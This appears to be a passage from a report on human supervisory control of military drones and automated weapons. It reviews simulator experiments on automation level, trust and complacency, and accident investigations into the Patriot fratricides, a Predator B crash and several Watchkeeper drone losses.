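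Riley and Strater found a similar pattern with real robots, in an experiment that Bray-Miners and colleagues also review. Twenty people drove ground robots through a maze in a laboratory. They navigated best when they drove one robot by hand while a second drove itself and prompted them for directions at junctions. They did worse when they drove both by hand or when the second robot drove itself without prompting them.

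Software can also prompt operators too often. *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (2013) compared three rates at which a planning system proposed new schedules for a mixed group of vehicles. Rapid replanning raised the operators' workload and made the whole system perform worse. A requirement for operator consent therefore also needs a limit on how many requests the operator receives.

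### False alarms, misses and complacency

Lowering an automated detector's threshold reduces misses but produces more false alarms, so designers choose the balance between the two when they set it. Bray-Miners and colleagues summarise eight experiments in which Wickens and Dixon studied both kinds of error, mostly with student pilots. Participants followed a drone's route and reported on assigned targets while searching for other targets and watching for system failures.

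People flying one drone needed fewer repeats of their instructions, found more targets and noticed more failures when they had a perfectly reliable autopilot. With two drones, the autopilot did not help people find other targets along the way, because even when relieved of flying, they could not pay enough attention to both camera feeds.

When the alerts produced many false alarms, people stopped believing them and were slow to leave what they were doing. They also became complacent, overlooking targets and failures that came without an alert. Software that missed things harmed performance less consistently, and only when the task it was meant to help with was demanding. The depot's designers trade false alarms against misses when they decide how suspicious a truck must look before the drone raises an alert. If they set the threshold low, the drone could raise twenty alerts about delivery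 vans in a night, and the operator may then hesitate over an alert about a real threat.

Complacency also appeared in a long series of US Air Force experiments in which people allocated imaging tasks to several drones, replanned their routes and analysed the pictures. *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) reports that people tended to miss a bad route after highly automated planning software had given them a run of good ones. With less automation, people did more of the planning themselves and the software's reliability affected them less.

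In the first of these experiments, people took longer to complete the routing task with high automation because they stopped to check a decision aid that they knew could be wrong. They were right to check, but doing so used up the time the software was supposed to save. Ruff and Calhoun concluded that the interface has to let people inspect the software's reasons quickly, especially at high levels of automation.

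### The trade-off between routine work and recovery

A single experiment with a few dozen people can mislead by chance, so a 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 of them. It found that more automation improves performance and reduces workload while it works as intended, but leaves people worse off when it fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call this pattern the "lumberjack effect" in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. The name comes from the observation that taller trees fall harder.

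The meta-analysis ranked the designs within each experiment by how much they automated, and compared that order with the order of the results. The measure was Kendall's tau, which in its simplest form is:

*τ* = (*C* − *D*) / *N*

Here *N* is the number of pairs of designs, *C* is the number of pairs in which the more automated design had the higher result, and *D* is the number in which it had the lower. Suppose an experiment tests three designs in order of increasing automation, and performance is lowest with the first and highest with the second. The more automated design has the higher result in two pairs and the lower in one, so *τ* = (2 − 1) / 3 = 0.33. A value of 1 means every step up in automation raised the result, and −1 means every step lowered it.

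| Measure | Experiments | Average *τ* with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance when a person must take over after a failure | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

The benefit in routine work is the most consistent of the four. The fall in workload is weaker, and two of the experiments found a strong rise instead. The method counts the direction of significant differences and ignores their size, so these figures do not show whether a person recovers half a second later or a minute later. A designer would need to know that delay to set a time budget like the depot's.

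One of the 18 experiments, by Endsley and Kaber (1999), illustrates the trade-off. Thirty people had to clear boxes from a screen before the boxes collided or reached the end of their path. They cleared more when the computer carried out the actions. After the automation failed, they recovered fastest when the computer had only been helping them carry out actions they chose themselves.

The meta-analysis also proposed a threshold between analysing information and deciding what to do, two stages in the four-stage model of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens. Software that labels a vehicle is still analysing information, while software that recommends a strike takes over part of the decision. In six experiments that compared designs on either side of this threshold, the correlation with routine performance rose to +0.68 and the correlation with recovery fell to −0.90. The likely explanation is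 that people who choose actions themselves keep track of the situation, which helps them when they have to take over.

Only two of those six experiments seem to have measured recovery, so the −0.90 figure rests on little evidence. If the threshold is real, management by consent, in which a system selects an action and waits for approval, is on the risky side of it even though a person has the final say. The depot's designers would do better to have the drone present evidence about a truck than propose an attack for the operator to approve.

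Most of the participants in the 18 experiments were students. Jamieson and Skraaning (2019), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the prediction on experts performing realistic tasks in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. They did not find the trade-off, and they considered the earlier evidence for it in complex work weak.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that this was "no proper test" of the effect. A null result is persuasive only if the experiment could have detected the effect. Realistic simulations make that hard because expert crews are few and every scenario involves many factors besides the level of automation. In a further exchange, Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that researchers can use such data to predict performance in any reasonably complex system. They regard complex systems as different in kind from simple ones,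 and prefer to draw design principles from studying them directly.

A large recent experiment supports the trade-off, though again with students. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), 204 undergraduates acted as air traffic controllers for three half-hour sessions. Half had software that highlighted every pair of aircraft at the same height on converging paths, and they judged for themselves which pairs would come too close. The other half had software that resolved conflicts on its own by sending one aircraft 1,000 feet higher. Each version failed on six of 30 conflicts.

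Students with the highlighting software resolved the conflicts that the software missed faster than students with the automatic climb. The highlighting group had been making the same judgement throughout the session, while the other group had mostly watched. This result fits the proposed threshold well, since highlighting only helps with analysis, while the automatic climb involves both a decision and an action. The result does not settle the argument about experts, whose years of training may keep them from losing track of the situation in an hour and a half.

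Given this dispute, a cautious military programme should expect the trade-off in new or lightly trained operators and test whether it occurs in experienced ones. The test has to include a failure that operators do not expect, because routine trials will make the more automated design look better.

### Trust, reliance and what the display shows

People's answers to questionnaires about trust often don't match their behaviour. Rebensky and colleagues asked volunteers how much they trusted the drones and found no significant difference between the four arrangements. The researchers also counted how often volunteers took their own photographs, which they treated as a sign of distrust. Volunteers did this most under advice, followed by consent.

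A photograph may not indicate distrust, because people with time to spare can look for targets that the drones missed, and the drones did miss some in this experiment. The team also removed six people whose trust ratings or photograph counts were far from the average. This is a common way to keep extreme scores from distorting a result, but in a study of trust it may remove the people who trust too much or too little.

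In a 2025 experiment, Griffiths and colleagues found that when students trusted the software more than they usually did, they went on to catch more of the conflicts it missed. An earlier experiment by the same group had found that rising trust made people slower to step in. Higher workload and fatigue predicted poorer recovery from the software's misses in the 2025 experiment, whereas workload had shown no effect in the earlier one. Given these mixed results, a designer could not safely use a trust rating to detect complacency.

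Trust also changes during a mission, and it may rise and fall at different rates. Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025) modelled this in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, using data from 51 unpaid volunteers. Each volunteer supervised a ring of simulated robots that searched a 50-kilometre square for 30 survivors. A wide ring searched faster, but a narrow one was better at confirming that it had found someone.

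In simplified form, their model updates trust *T* from one moment to the next according to the system's performance *P*:

*T*(next) = *aT* + *bP*

The model uses one pair of values for *a* and *b* when performance falls below an acceptable level, and another pair when it does not. As an invented example, suppose *P* is the number of points above or below that level, *a* is 1, and *b* is 0.4 for bad performance and 0.1 for good. A result 20 points below the acceptable level then lowers trust by 8 points, while a result 20 points above it raises trust by only 2, so it takes four such good results to make up for one bad one. Williams and colleagues also group people whose trust responds in similar ways, so that a control station could estimate an operator's trust without constantly asking, although the estimate would not show whether the trust was deserved.

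A transparent system is designed to improve reliance directly by showing operators its plan, reasons and uncertainty, so that they can tell good recommendations from bad ones. An experiment on such a display has to count the bad recommendations that operators reject, because a rise in stated trust could mean that they are accepting more bad recommendations.

NASA-hosted slides on automation present transparency as a way to reduce the problems that follow when highly automated systems fail. This is plausible, since loss of awareness is part of the proposed cause. But a display that helps someone compare two plans without time pressure may not help an operator who has a few seconds to judge a truck. Rebensky and colleagues suggest a simpler form of transparency, in which the software rates its confidence in each label so that the operator knows which ones to check. This would work only if the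 software gave lower ratings to the labels it got wrong.

The display can also help operators switch attention from one drone to another. Ruff and Calhoun report a test of three ways to change camera views. The picture could jump straight to the second drone, or the display could pull back to a wide synthetic view and then zoom in on the second drone's camera. The zoom took several seconds, but it helped people decide where to point the new camera. The results favoured a version in which the operator could look around the wide view and choose when to zoom in. For the depot, where the time budget leaves 1.5 seconds for switching, a five-second zoom would suit routine patrols but not an attack.

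### Changing the level during a mission

Researchers have also tested both adaptive autonomy, in which the machine changes the level during a mission, and operator-adjustable autonomy, in which the operator does. Parasuraman, Cosenzo and de Visser (2009) tested an adaptive scheme with 16 people who supervised both air and ground vehicles on a simulated reconnaissance mission. Bray-Miners and colleagues do not record whether these participants had military experience.

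The participants identified targets, planned routes, answered radio calls and watched for changes to the icons on a map. In one condition they had no automation. In another, target-recognition software switched on halfway through for everyone. In the adaptive condition, it switched on at that point only for people who were noticing too few changes. People noticed more changes with either kind of automation than with none. They noticed the most with the adaptive kind, which they also rated as the least work. Target identification, the task the software helped with, did not improve.

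The result is hard to interpret. Three people in the adaptive condition were doing well enough that the software never switched on. Everyone else in that condition received the same help at the same halfway point as people in the fixed condition, so it is unclear why adaptation should have helped them more.

The US Air Force series tried to separate these effects. Its software raised the level of automation for image analysis when people performed badly across several tasks, and lowered it when they did well. Ruff and Calhoun report that people performed better with this scheme than with a fixed level, and preferred it. But the level went up more often than it came down, because people scored better with more automation, which made it hard to meet the criterion for lowering it. The researchers then made reductions easier, and the benefit remained.

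Ruff and Calhoun next tested whether the timing of automation changes mattered. Of 24 participants, some had automation that changed in response to their performance, and others had automation that changed at set times. The two groups did not differ significantly. The benefit may therefore come from the change itself, which could bring back wandering attention, rather than from getting help when it is needed. The comparison is imperfect because the performance-based group experienced more changes. Ruff and Calhoun recommended a stricter test in which each person in the timed group would get the same changes as a partner in the performance-based group.

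Changing the control mode can also reduce operators' awareness of the situation. In an experiment by Kaber, Wright and Sheik-Nainar (2006), 32 people controlled a simulated vehicle that disposed of underwater mines. According to Bray-Miners and colleagues, the operators' awareness was always lower after the mode changed than before. An adaptive system that changes modes when the operator is overloaded would reduce awareness when the operator is already struggling to keep up.

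Operator-adjustable autonomy avoids surprise changes in the autonomy level. When Ruff and Calhoun's participants could set the level themselves, they noticed slightly more unexpected changes than with the adaptive scheme, but took slightly longer over the image analysis. Personality strongly influenced the level they chose. The most extraverted people preferred the highest level, at which the software acted unless they vetoed it, while less extraverted people preferred to give consent. An army that lets operators choose their own level may therefore get different amounts of human control from different crews on the same mission. That would be tolerable for analysing images, but it is a good reason to set a fixed rule for weapon release.

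Miller and Parasuraman's "playbook" gives operators a quicker way to delegate. As in team sports, the operator calls a predefined play, such as "search this road", and the vehicles plan the details. *Delegation Interfaces for Human Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (2006) sets out the theory and possible applications. Squire, Trafton and Parasuraman tested the idea in a game of capture the flag between teams of simulated robots. Bray-Miners and colleagues report that players finished sooner when they could call plays than when they had to send robots to points on a map. But players took longest to switch between attack and defence when they could only call plays. Those who could use both methods switched faster than those limited to plays and tended to finish the game soonest, though the difference in finishing time was not statistically significant.

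Ruff and Calhoun describe a similar approach called FLEX-IT, an interface that lets a drone operator switch between flying by hand, sketching a short path ahead of the aircraft and calling a play by voice. Nineteen drone operators saw storyboards and a demonstration, and found the idea sensible and promising. Their ratings did not measure whether it would improve their performance. In a separate small experiment, people could usually sketch a path in under a minute. Ruff and Calhoun estimated that this would save 90% of the attention needed to fly the same path by hand.

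Another finding from the Air Force series complicates the advice to set autonomy function by function. People first allocated tasks to drones and then replanned the routes, and the experimenters set the automation of each step to high or low. People finished both steps faster when the levels matched. In a harder version of the experiment, they also performed better on several tasks with matching levels. Ruff and Calhoun attribute the worse results with mismatched levels to mode confusion, in which operators act on a wrong belief about what the software is doing. Designers still have to choose a level for each function, but they should then test the functions together, because levels that make sense separately can confuse operators when combined.

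### What a simulator leaves out

These experiments support causal claims better than any other evidence on human control. When the same 41 people catch fewer errors with one arrangement than another, and the order of the arrangements varies from person to person, talent and practice are unlikely to explain the difference. But the difference might not be the same size for a military crew.

One reason is that Rebensky and colleagues' missions lasted five minutes, after about ten minutes of training and a three-minute practice run, while the depot's requirement is for four-hour shifts. In Griffiths and colleagues' experiment, fatigue predicted poorer recovery within sessions totaling only 90 minutes, so longer shifts could make the problem much worse. But experience might reduce the problem, because crews who use the same software for months learn where it goes wrong.

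Failures are also far more common in a simulator than in service, because experimenters need frequent failures to collect enough data. Griffiths and colleagues' students encountered one about every 15 minutes, and Rebensky and colleagues told their volunteers that the drones would be right about 90% of the time. An operator whose software fails once in six months has much less reason to stay alert, so experiments may well underestimate complacency. Experimenters also usually script the failures, spreading a few mistakes evenly over the session, whereas an AI classifier in service may make a run of related errors when the light changes or an enemy paints its vehicles a different colour.

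Volunteers in these simulations cannot kill anyone or be killed, and no commander is waiting for a strike. How these pressures would change an operator's behavior is hard to predict. Fear of hitting civilians could make an operator check every label, while a commander who wants a quick answer could make the same operator accept the labels without checking. An experimenter can imitate some command pressure by having an officer demand decisions over the radio, but cannot ethically put lives at risk.

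The experiments described here also provide little evidence on whether control is hard to change after a system exists, because none compared a control scheme built in from the start with the same scheme added later. In *Human Factor Analysis in Robotic and Autonomous Systems for Military Applications*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) reviewed 38 studies and describe early attention to human factors as key to safe and successful adoption. But they take that view from earlier reports, and add that designers still lack reliable guidance on what to evaluate.

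A fair test would need two teams with the same budget and mission. One would design the vehicle, software and control station together, and the other would add the operator's controls to a finished vehicle. Researchers could compare what each team spent and how well operators performed with each system. Existing simulators cannot replace this test because their builders made them easy to change. In the Air Force's test software, for example, an experimenter could move a task from consent to exception by changing a setting, without paying a contractor, recalling aircraft or retraining crews.

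## Accident investigations: what failed between crew and machine

Accident investigators use wreckage, computer logs and interviews to reconstruct what the crew knew at each moment. Unlike experimenters using a simulator, they cannot choose when the automation fails. They have closely examined how crew and machine interacted in the Patriot missile system's shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 2003, the crash of a civil Predator B in 2006, and the British Army's losses of its Watchkeeper drone from 2014 onwards.

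### Patriot: approving the software's mistake

Patriot is an American ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its crew's job is supervisory control, although Patriot is not an unmanned vehicle, since the crew sits close to the radar. The software tracks objects, classifies each one by how it flies and recommends which to engage. In semi-automatic mode, an operator approves each shot. In automatic mode, the system fires at the threats it has identified unless someone stops it.

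As a British Tornado returned to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22–23 March 2003, a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry, whose findings appeared in 2004, thought the software's criteria for such missiles were too broad because they covered types from around the world rather than only those Iraq might have.

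The battery's crew saw a missile symbol coming towards them on their display. They interrogated the Tornado's identification transponder and got no reply, probably because it had failed. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had no good way to ask battalion headquarters, which had a wider picture. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen in the Tornado.

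This was management by consent, and the crew had far more than the eight seconds available at the depot. But nearly everything they knew about the object came from the software that had misclassified it, so their approval was not an independent check. The board found that their training had focused on recognising generic threats rather than spotting false alarms.

On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq. *Army of None* (Scharre, 2018) describes the sequence. After the Tornado's loss, crews kept their launchers on standby so that no missile could fire until someone made the launchers ready. That evening, a false track appeared that looked like a ballistic missile. The battalion ordered a battery to bring its launchers to ready, which people there understood as preparation. The battery was still in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready.

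The standby setting had become the only barrier to firing, although it looked like a stage of preparation. A designer could have shown the crew that leaving standby would allow the system to fire, for instance by requiring a separate confirmation before a launcher became ready in automatic mode. The crew would then have had a chance at the console to question the order before a missile was fired.

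John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, studied the crews for the Army after the war. He and his colleagues gave two explanations in *The Human Side of Automation* (2005). First, the Army had automated one function after another without working out what was left for the operators to do. Second, it had trained crews through drills with predictable answers and put inexperienced people in charge of decisions that needed expert judgement. Misclassified tracks had already appeared in tests and exercises, but crews had not learned to expect them. Telling such a crew to be more vigilant would do little if its members did not know what a wrong classification looks like.

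In 2005, a Defense Science Board task force on Patriot reached a compatible view and called for more operator involvement and control, which would need new software and displays as well as different training. The Army added satellite radios to improve communication between units and changed the software that identifies and classifies tracks. Hawley argued in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the Army had found it easier to change equipment than to change how it trained and assigned crews.

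### Predator B: one lever with two jobs

US Customs and Border Protection used the Predator B, which the Air Force calls the Reaper, to watch the Mexican border. The aircraft's control station had two almost identical consoles, and either could be used to fly the aircraft while the other was used to operate the camera. On the flying console, a lever controlled the engine's fuel supply and propeller. When a console was set to operate the camera, the same lever controlled the iris, which sets how much light reaches the sensor.

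In the early hours of 25 April 2006, the console used to fly an unmanned aircraft locked up during a patrol near Nogales, Arizona. The pilot transferred control to the camera console without going through the checklist, which required him to match the levers on the two consoles first. The lever that had controlled the camera's iris now controlled the engine's fuel, and its position shut off the fuel and stopped the engine.

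The pilot saw that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why. He switched off the ground transmitter, expecting the lost-link programme to make the aircraft climb and circle while he sorted out the problem. Without engine power, it could not climb. It sank below the ground antenna's line of sight and shut down electrical equipment, including its transponder and satellite link, to save its battery. It crashed near houses without hurting anyone.

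The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates civil accidents in the United States, named the missed checklist and the absence of an instructor as parts of the probable cause. The operating agency had cleared the pilot to fly the Predator B only with an instructor in the control station. He had 27 hours on the type, after more than 500 on the smaller Predator. The Board also listed repeated, unresolved console lockups, inadequate maintenance by the manufacturer, and poor oversight by the operating agency.

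The most important design decision was to let a transfer take effect while the levers were in different positions. The only protection was a checklist, which pilots would need mainly when a console had just frozen in flight. Software could have compared the lever positions and blocked the transfer, or kept the engine at its last setting until the pilot moved the lever. The Board later recommended changes to prevent inadvertent engine shutdowns and to make the most serious warnings stand out.

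The Reaper at Kanoya, seventeen years later, likewise obeyed a lever position that nobody had chosen for the moment when control changed hands.

### Watchkeeper: an aircraft without a stick

Watchkeeper is a surveillance drone with a wingspan of about 11 metres. The defence company Thales UK developed it for the British Army under a contract signed in 2005. Its flight computer has full authority over the control surfaces, so the crew can send commands but cannot fly the aircraft by hand. If a landing goes badly, they can abort it, tell the computer to ignore some of the conditions that would make it abort, or cut the engine.

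*Watchkeeper 006* (2016), the Defence Safety Authority's official inquiry into one of the crashes, lists 21 conditions that could cause an aborted landing. Crews could override twelve of them individually. To override the others, they had to use "master override", which made the aircraft continue its approach whatever the computer detected, unless the crew aborted the landing themselves. Thales had advised using it when another circuit of the airfield would put lives at greater risk.

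The computer also had to work out when the aircraft had landed. Watchkeeper's forerunner, the Hermes 450, detected this with a mechanical switch on its main landing gear. Some of these switches had failed, and the Army wanted to use rough landing strips that could damage them, so Thales relied on software for Watchkeeper instead.

The software began looking for a touchdown when its laser altimeters showed less than 1 metre. It then calculated a value from two measurements:

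*G* = *a* − *q*

Here *a* is a measure of vertical acceleration in metres per second squared, and *q* is the rate at which the nose is rising, in degrees per second. When the main wheels hit a runway, the jolt makes *a* positive and the dropping nose makes *q* negative, so *G* is large. The software registered a touchdown when *G* stayed above 7 for a tenth of a second. But a sharp enough dive could pass the same test. For example, if *a* were −4 and *q* were −12, *G* would be 8. The altimeter condition was supposed to prevent a false touchdown signal, since nobody expected a reading of less than 1 metre at height.

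### Two crashes under master override

The first Watchkeeper lost in this way was WK031, on 16 October 2014. Civilian operators were bringing it back to West Wales Airport ahead of thunderstorms. According to FlightGlobal, they feared that the laser altimeters would misread a wet runway and trigger an abort, so they selected the override for altimeter disagreement and then master override. In turbulence, the computer registered a touchdown while the aircraft was still 10–15 feet up. It pushed the nose down, as it would after a real landing to keep the nosewheel on the runway, and the aircraft crashed. The crew's display showed that the aircraft had landed, and they learned of the crash from a crash call on the tower's radio frequency.

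Here, master override removed a safeguard and also affected how the computer detected touchdown. When the computer rejected both altimeters under master override, it began checking for touchdown at 20 metres instead of 1 metre, to allow for errors in satellite height. This gave turbulence far longer to produce a false result. A crew who thought of master override as "land regardless" would not have guessed that it could also change the touchdown check.

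On 2 November 2015 an Army crew launched WK006, a Watchkeeper unmanned aircraft, from Boscombe Down in southern England. Fog and low cloud covered the runway, which the captain saw as a good chance to demonstrate the aircraft's radar. The pilot and payload operator had each flown Watchkeeper for fewer than 50 hours and were making their first flight since qualifying. By the time the aircraft returned, the ground radar and beacon used for landing had stopped working, so it had to land by satellite navigation with the cloud base below 100 feet.

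The crew first followed the published procedure for low cloud, which told them to override ground proximity warnings. The inquiry noted a known fault in the system that swapped the overrides for ground proximity and altitude deviation. On each of the first two approaches, the laser altimeters picked up reflections from cloud and showed less than 1 metre while the aircraft was more than 300 feet up. Each time, the computer started searching for a touchdown, failed to complete the landing sequence within 2.8 seconds, and aborted.

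The crew saw the message "LAND STATUS TIMEOUT", which did not indicate that the computer had begun looking for the runway in a cloud. A timeout had no individual override, so the crew could suppress that abort only by using the master override, which suppressed all aborts. They selected it after a discussion with the officer who had authorised the flight.

| Time before impact | Height | What the computer did on the third approach |
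|---|---|---|
| 62 seconds | 362 feet | Took altimeter readings of 0.34 and 0.94 metres as valid and started looking for touchdown |
| 61 seconds | Above 325 feet | Registered a touchdown as the aircraft dipped to join its glide path, then a bounce |
| 59 seconds | Above 325 feet | Timed out, but did not abort because of the override |
| 58 seconds | 325 feet | Recorded that the aircraft was on the ground |
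| 22 seconds | 136 feet | Found the altimeters in error and rejected both |
| 1.5 seconds | 23 feet or less | Pushed the nose down, as after a landing |

For almost a minute, the aircraft flew a normal approach while its computer wrongly recorded it as on the ground. The computer rejected the altimeters whose readings had caused the error, but it had no rule for correcting the record. The operators briefly saw "air jump", the computer's term for a bounce, on a display. A manual abort should have worked and would have reset the record to "in air", but the crew had no clear warning that they needed to abort.

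The Defence Safety Authority listed three causal factors: the use of the laser altimeters so early in the approach, the cloud beneath the aircraft, and flawed software logic. The manufacturer gave the altimeters an effective range of up to 50 metres, but the approach began at about 110 metres. An accurate reading was therefore unlikely at that height, and the software did not compare the readings with barometric or satellite height when it first used them. The panel listed the decision to fly in that weather as a contributory factor.

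The same false readings had caused two safe aborts, and they led to a crash only after the crew used master override. But the designers had supplied that function for getting past faults, and the crew were using it on what looked like a nuisance fault. A display that read "Touchdown sensed at 325 feet" would have given them a reason to stop.

The manuals had also misled the crew about the weather Watchkeeper could fly in. *Poor software design led to second £1m Army spy drone crash* (The Register, 2016) quotes Air Marshal Dick Garwood's comment on the inquiry that Thales's documents described Watchkeeper as an all-weather aircraft, "which is not true". Thales had applied a cloud limit at its own test airfield since 2013 without telling the Army operators at Boscombe Down. The crew trusted the aircraft to do what its documents described, which was more than it could do.

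### The drone that was already climbing

Two more Watchkeepers, WK042 and WK043, crashed into Cardigan Bay in February and March 2017. The Register's *Two drones, two crashes in two months* (2017) reported that the Army grounded the other 52 for four months. According to Janes, the inquiries found shortfalls in the flight-control system and in cold-weather operation. A former head of the safety authority criticised Thales and the ministry for not fully understanding how the aircraft worked and for giving its operators too much complexity to handle.

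Morning Star's *IT glitch caused fourth army drone crash near Welsh village, report finds* attributes the loss of WK043 to a computer failure, with inadequate training as a contributing factor. Landing overrides are an unlikely explanation because they only have an effect during take-off and landing, and the aircraft crashed about 20 minutes into its flight.

WK050 crashed on 13 June 2018 after almost the opposite confusion from the one that destroyed WK006. The aircraft touched down in a gusting crosswind at West Wales Airport, but its computer did not detect the touchdown, so it automatically aborted the landing and began to climb. The crew saw grass beneath the aircraft on video and believed that it had landed and run off the runway. The pilot commanded an abort, saw no response, and cut the engine, at a height of 12 metres according to Forces News. The aircraft glided over a road and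 hit a tree.

Lynch, Banks and colleagues reconstruct in *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* why cutting the engine seemed sensible inside the control station. The operator had turned the camera backwards before landing to protect its lens, so the crew had only a partial view. They were used to drift off the centreline at that airport, and air traffic control had just reported a touchdown. They also knew from trials that the aircraft slowed much faster on grass than on a runway, which made cutting the engine seem urgent.

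Another screen showed the automatic abort, but the alert was not prominent and nobody noticed it. The emergency lasted about six seconds. Five people were in the station, including an instructor and a spare pilot, who also called out "engine cut". Having extra people there did not help because most of them were looking at the same picture.

The official inquiry named the engine cut as the cause, the crew's loss of situational awareness as a causal factor and the display as a contributing factor. Lynch and colleagues suggest a more conspicuous alert, possibly an audible one. They also suggest either switching off the video during landing or training crews when to use it. A simple interlock might also help, such as requiring confirmation before cutting the engine during a climb. But this could be dangerous if the computer incorrectly detected a climb, and Watchkeeper's system had already misjudged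 whether the aircraft was on the ground.

| Aircraft | Part that override or intervention played |
|---|---|
| WK031, 2014 | Master override suppressed aborts; the search for touchdown began at 20 metres |
| WK006, 2015 | Master override suppressed an abort that had worked twice that afternoon |
| WK042, 2017 | Inquiry pointed to technical shortfalls; no landing override established as a cause |
| WK043, 2017 | Computer failure; a landing override is unlikely to have mattered |
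| WK050, 2018 | The crew cut the engine during an automatic go-around |

An intervention in the last minute would probably have saved WK006, so the WK050 accident alone is not enough reason to have crews intervene less. In both cases the crew needed to know what state the computer had recorded and why.

### Why the human-error percentages disagree

Single accidents cannot show how common such failures are, so several researchers have counted them across American military fleets. Tvaryanas, Thompson and Constable (2006), in *Human factors in remotely piloted aircraft operations*, classified 221 mishaps from the fiscal years 1994 to 2003. Kevin Williams of the US Federal Aviation Administration compared types of aircraft in *A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data* (2004). Oncu and Yildiz (2014) reviewed a later set of accidents, and Lynch and colleagues summarise their review.

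| Study | Accidents | Result | What the percentage counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tvaryanas and colleagues | 221, fiscal years 1994–2003 | 60% | Mishaps with at least one human cause, including poor supervision or organisation |
| Williams | Separate fleets, records up to about 2003 | 21% for the Shadow, 28% for the Pioneer, 47% for the Hunter, 67% for the Predator | Accidents in which human factors played a part |
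| Oncu and Yildiz | 68, from 2011 to 2014 | 38% | Causal factors that were unsafe acts |

The 60% is a share of accidents and the 38% is a share of factors, so the lower figure does not show that crews improved. A single accident can have several factors. If every accident involved one crew error, one supervisory failure and two mechanical faults, crew error would appear in 100% of the accidents but make up 25% of the factors. Oncu and Yildiz also classed 53% of the unsafe acts as errors of judgement or decision, which is about 20% of all the factors.

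Equipment reliability also changes the percentages. Suppose a fleet has 100 accidents, 60 with a human cause and 40 purely mechanical. If a better engine prevents half of the mechanical ones, the human share rises from 60% to 75%, although the crews make as many mistakes as before. The Pioneer and the Shadow broke down often, which helps explain why human causes appear in a smaller share of their accidents than of the Predator's.

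The share of accidents attributed to human factors also depends on how the aircraft lands. A pilot beside the runway landed the Hunter by radio control, and left and right were reversed for him whenever the aircraft flew towards him. The Shadow landed automatically, so its crews could not confuse left and right during landing. Williams's percentages therefore partly reflect differences in design, not just differences between crews.

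None of these headline figures gives the share due to the interface. Tvaryanas and colleagues come closest with their "technological environment" category, which includes displays, controls and automation. This category predicted unsafe acts in the Air Force and Navy but not in the Army, where organisation, crew coordination and attitudes were better predictors. In *Minimizing Human Factors Mishaps in Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Waraich and colleagues (2013) looked for a remedy in existing ergonomic standards for computer workstations.

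The share of accidents attributed to the interface would depend heavily on the coder in any case. For the Arizona accident, one investigator might record a procedural error because the pilot skipped a checklist, while another might record a control that changed its function, and both would be right. A coding scheme that allows several causes can include both, but coders who must choose a single primary cause will usually choose the last person who acted.

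### Design against the other causes

Training and supervision would have prevented some of these accidents without changing the machines. An instructor in the Arizona station might well have called for the checklist. In the last part of the Boscombe Down inquiry, the Defence Safety Authority (2016) found that the unit supervised flying inadequately and kept such poor records that the panel could not establish who was current. The flying supervisor was not qualified on Watchkeeper and had to rely on others to decide whether to launch.

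Maintenance also deserves more blame than it usually gets in discussions of human control. If engineers had fixed the console lockups, the Arizona pilot would not have needed to transfer control. The failed landing equipment explains less of the Boscombe Down accident, because the false touchdown came from altimeters that were working.

Design is the strongest explanation for WK006. The crew followed the cloud procedure in their flight cards, and no reasonable amount of practice would have revealed that the computer had recorded a landing at 325 feet. Design and training are more equal explanations in the Patriot case. Better classification would have protected the Tornado, but a crew that had practised with false tracks might have done so too. For the Predator B, the lever created the hazard, and whether anyone would catch it depended on the crew's preparation.

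Training is also a poor substitute for design when a mistake is easy to make and the situation is rare. A checklist works only if every pilot follows it at every transfer, even when tired and facing a frozen screen. Software that blocks a transfer while the levers are mismatched, if designed correctly, doesn't depend on the pilot remembering to check them. Its designers must still allow for emergencies in which the pilot has good reason to transfer control anyway.

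### What investigators cannot reconstruct

Investigators know the outcome of an accident, which affects which details look important. Lynch and colleagues drew one diagram of what the WK050 crew did and another of what they should have done, in which the pilots watch the correct screen. This is a fair way to find weaknesses in a display, but before the crash the crew had no way of knowing that this screen would matter more than the video. The paper's reconstruction also started from the official report rather than new interviews, and three of its five authors had Thales affiliations.

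Investigators need the manufacturer's help to understand a modern aircraft's computers. The WK006 panel began with an analysis by Elbit, the Israeli company that owned the software specification, and then checked that analysis against the recorded data. Panel members could read the full specification only under the supervision of Thales and its joint venture with Elbit. When the Ministry of Defence (2019) released the WK050 report under freedom of information law, it withheld some of the contractor's technical details to protect commercial interests, so outside engineers may lack the information they need to judge the design.

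Successful interventions leave much less of a record. When a crew uses master override in bad weather and lands safely, no inquiry explains why it worked. Without a count of those landings, nobody can calculate the risk of using the override or compare it with the risk of going round again. The choice of denominator also matters, as the Patriot figures show. The Defense Science Board's 2005 study counted nine ballistic missiles that Patriot engaged during the war. Patriot also shot down two friendly aircraft, which amounts to 18% of its 11 engagements, or about one shootdown per 20,000 sorties, given the 41,000 that coalition aircraft flew.

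An inquiry also cannot rerun the accident with a different machine. The WK006 panel recommended software that could not register a landing while the aircraft was still in the air, and it is hard to disagree. The mechanical switch is a less certain remedy. It would probably have prevented that false touchdown, but the same kind of switch had failed on the Hermes 450, and a broken one could have caused other accidents on the rough strips where the Army planned to land.

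## Programme records: the cost and difficulty of changing control later

The panel that investigated the loss of WK006 recommended new touchdown software for a fleet the Army already owned. If such changes are cheap, programmes do not need to get human control right at first. Engineers who argue for settling it early often cite the cost of correcting mistakes during development, which is a different problem from changing systems already delivered.

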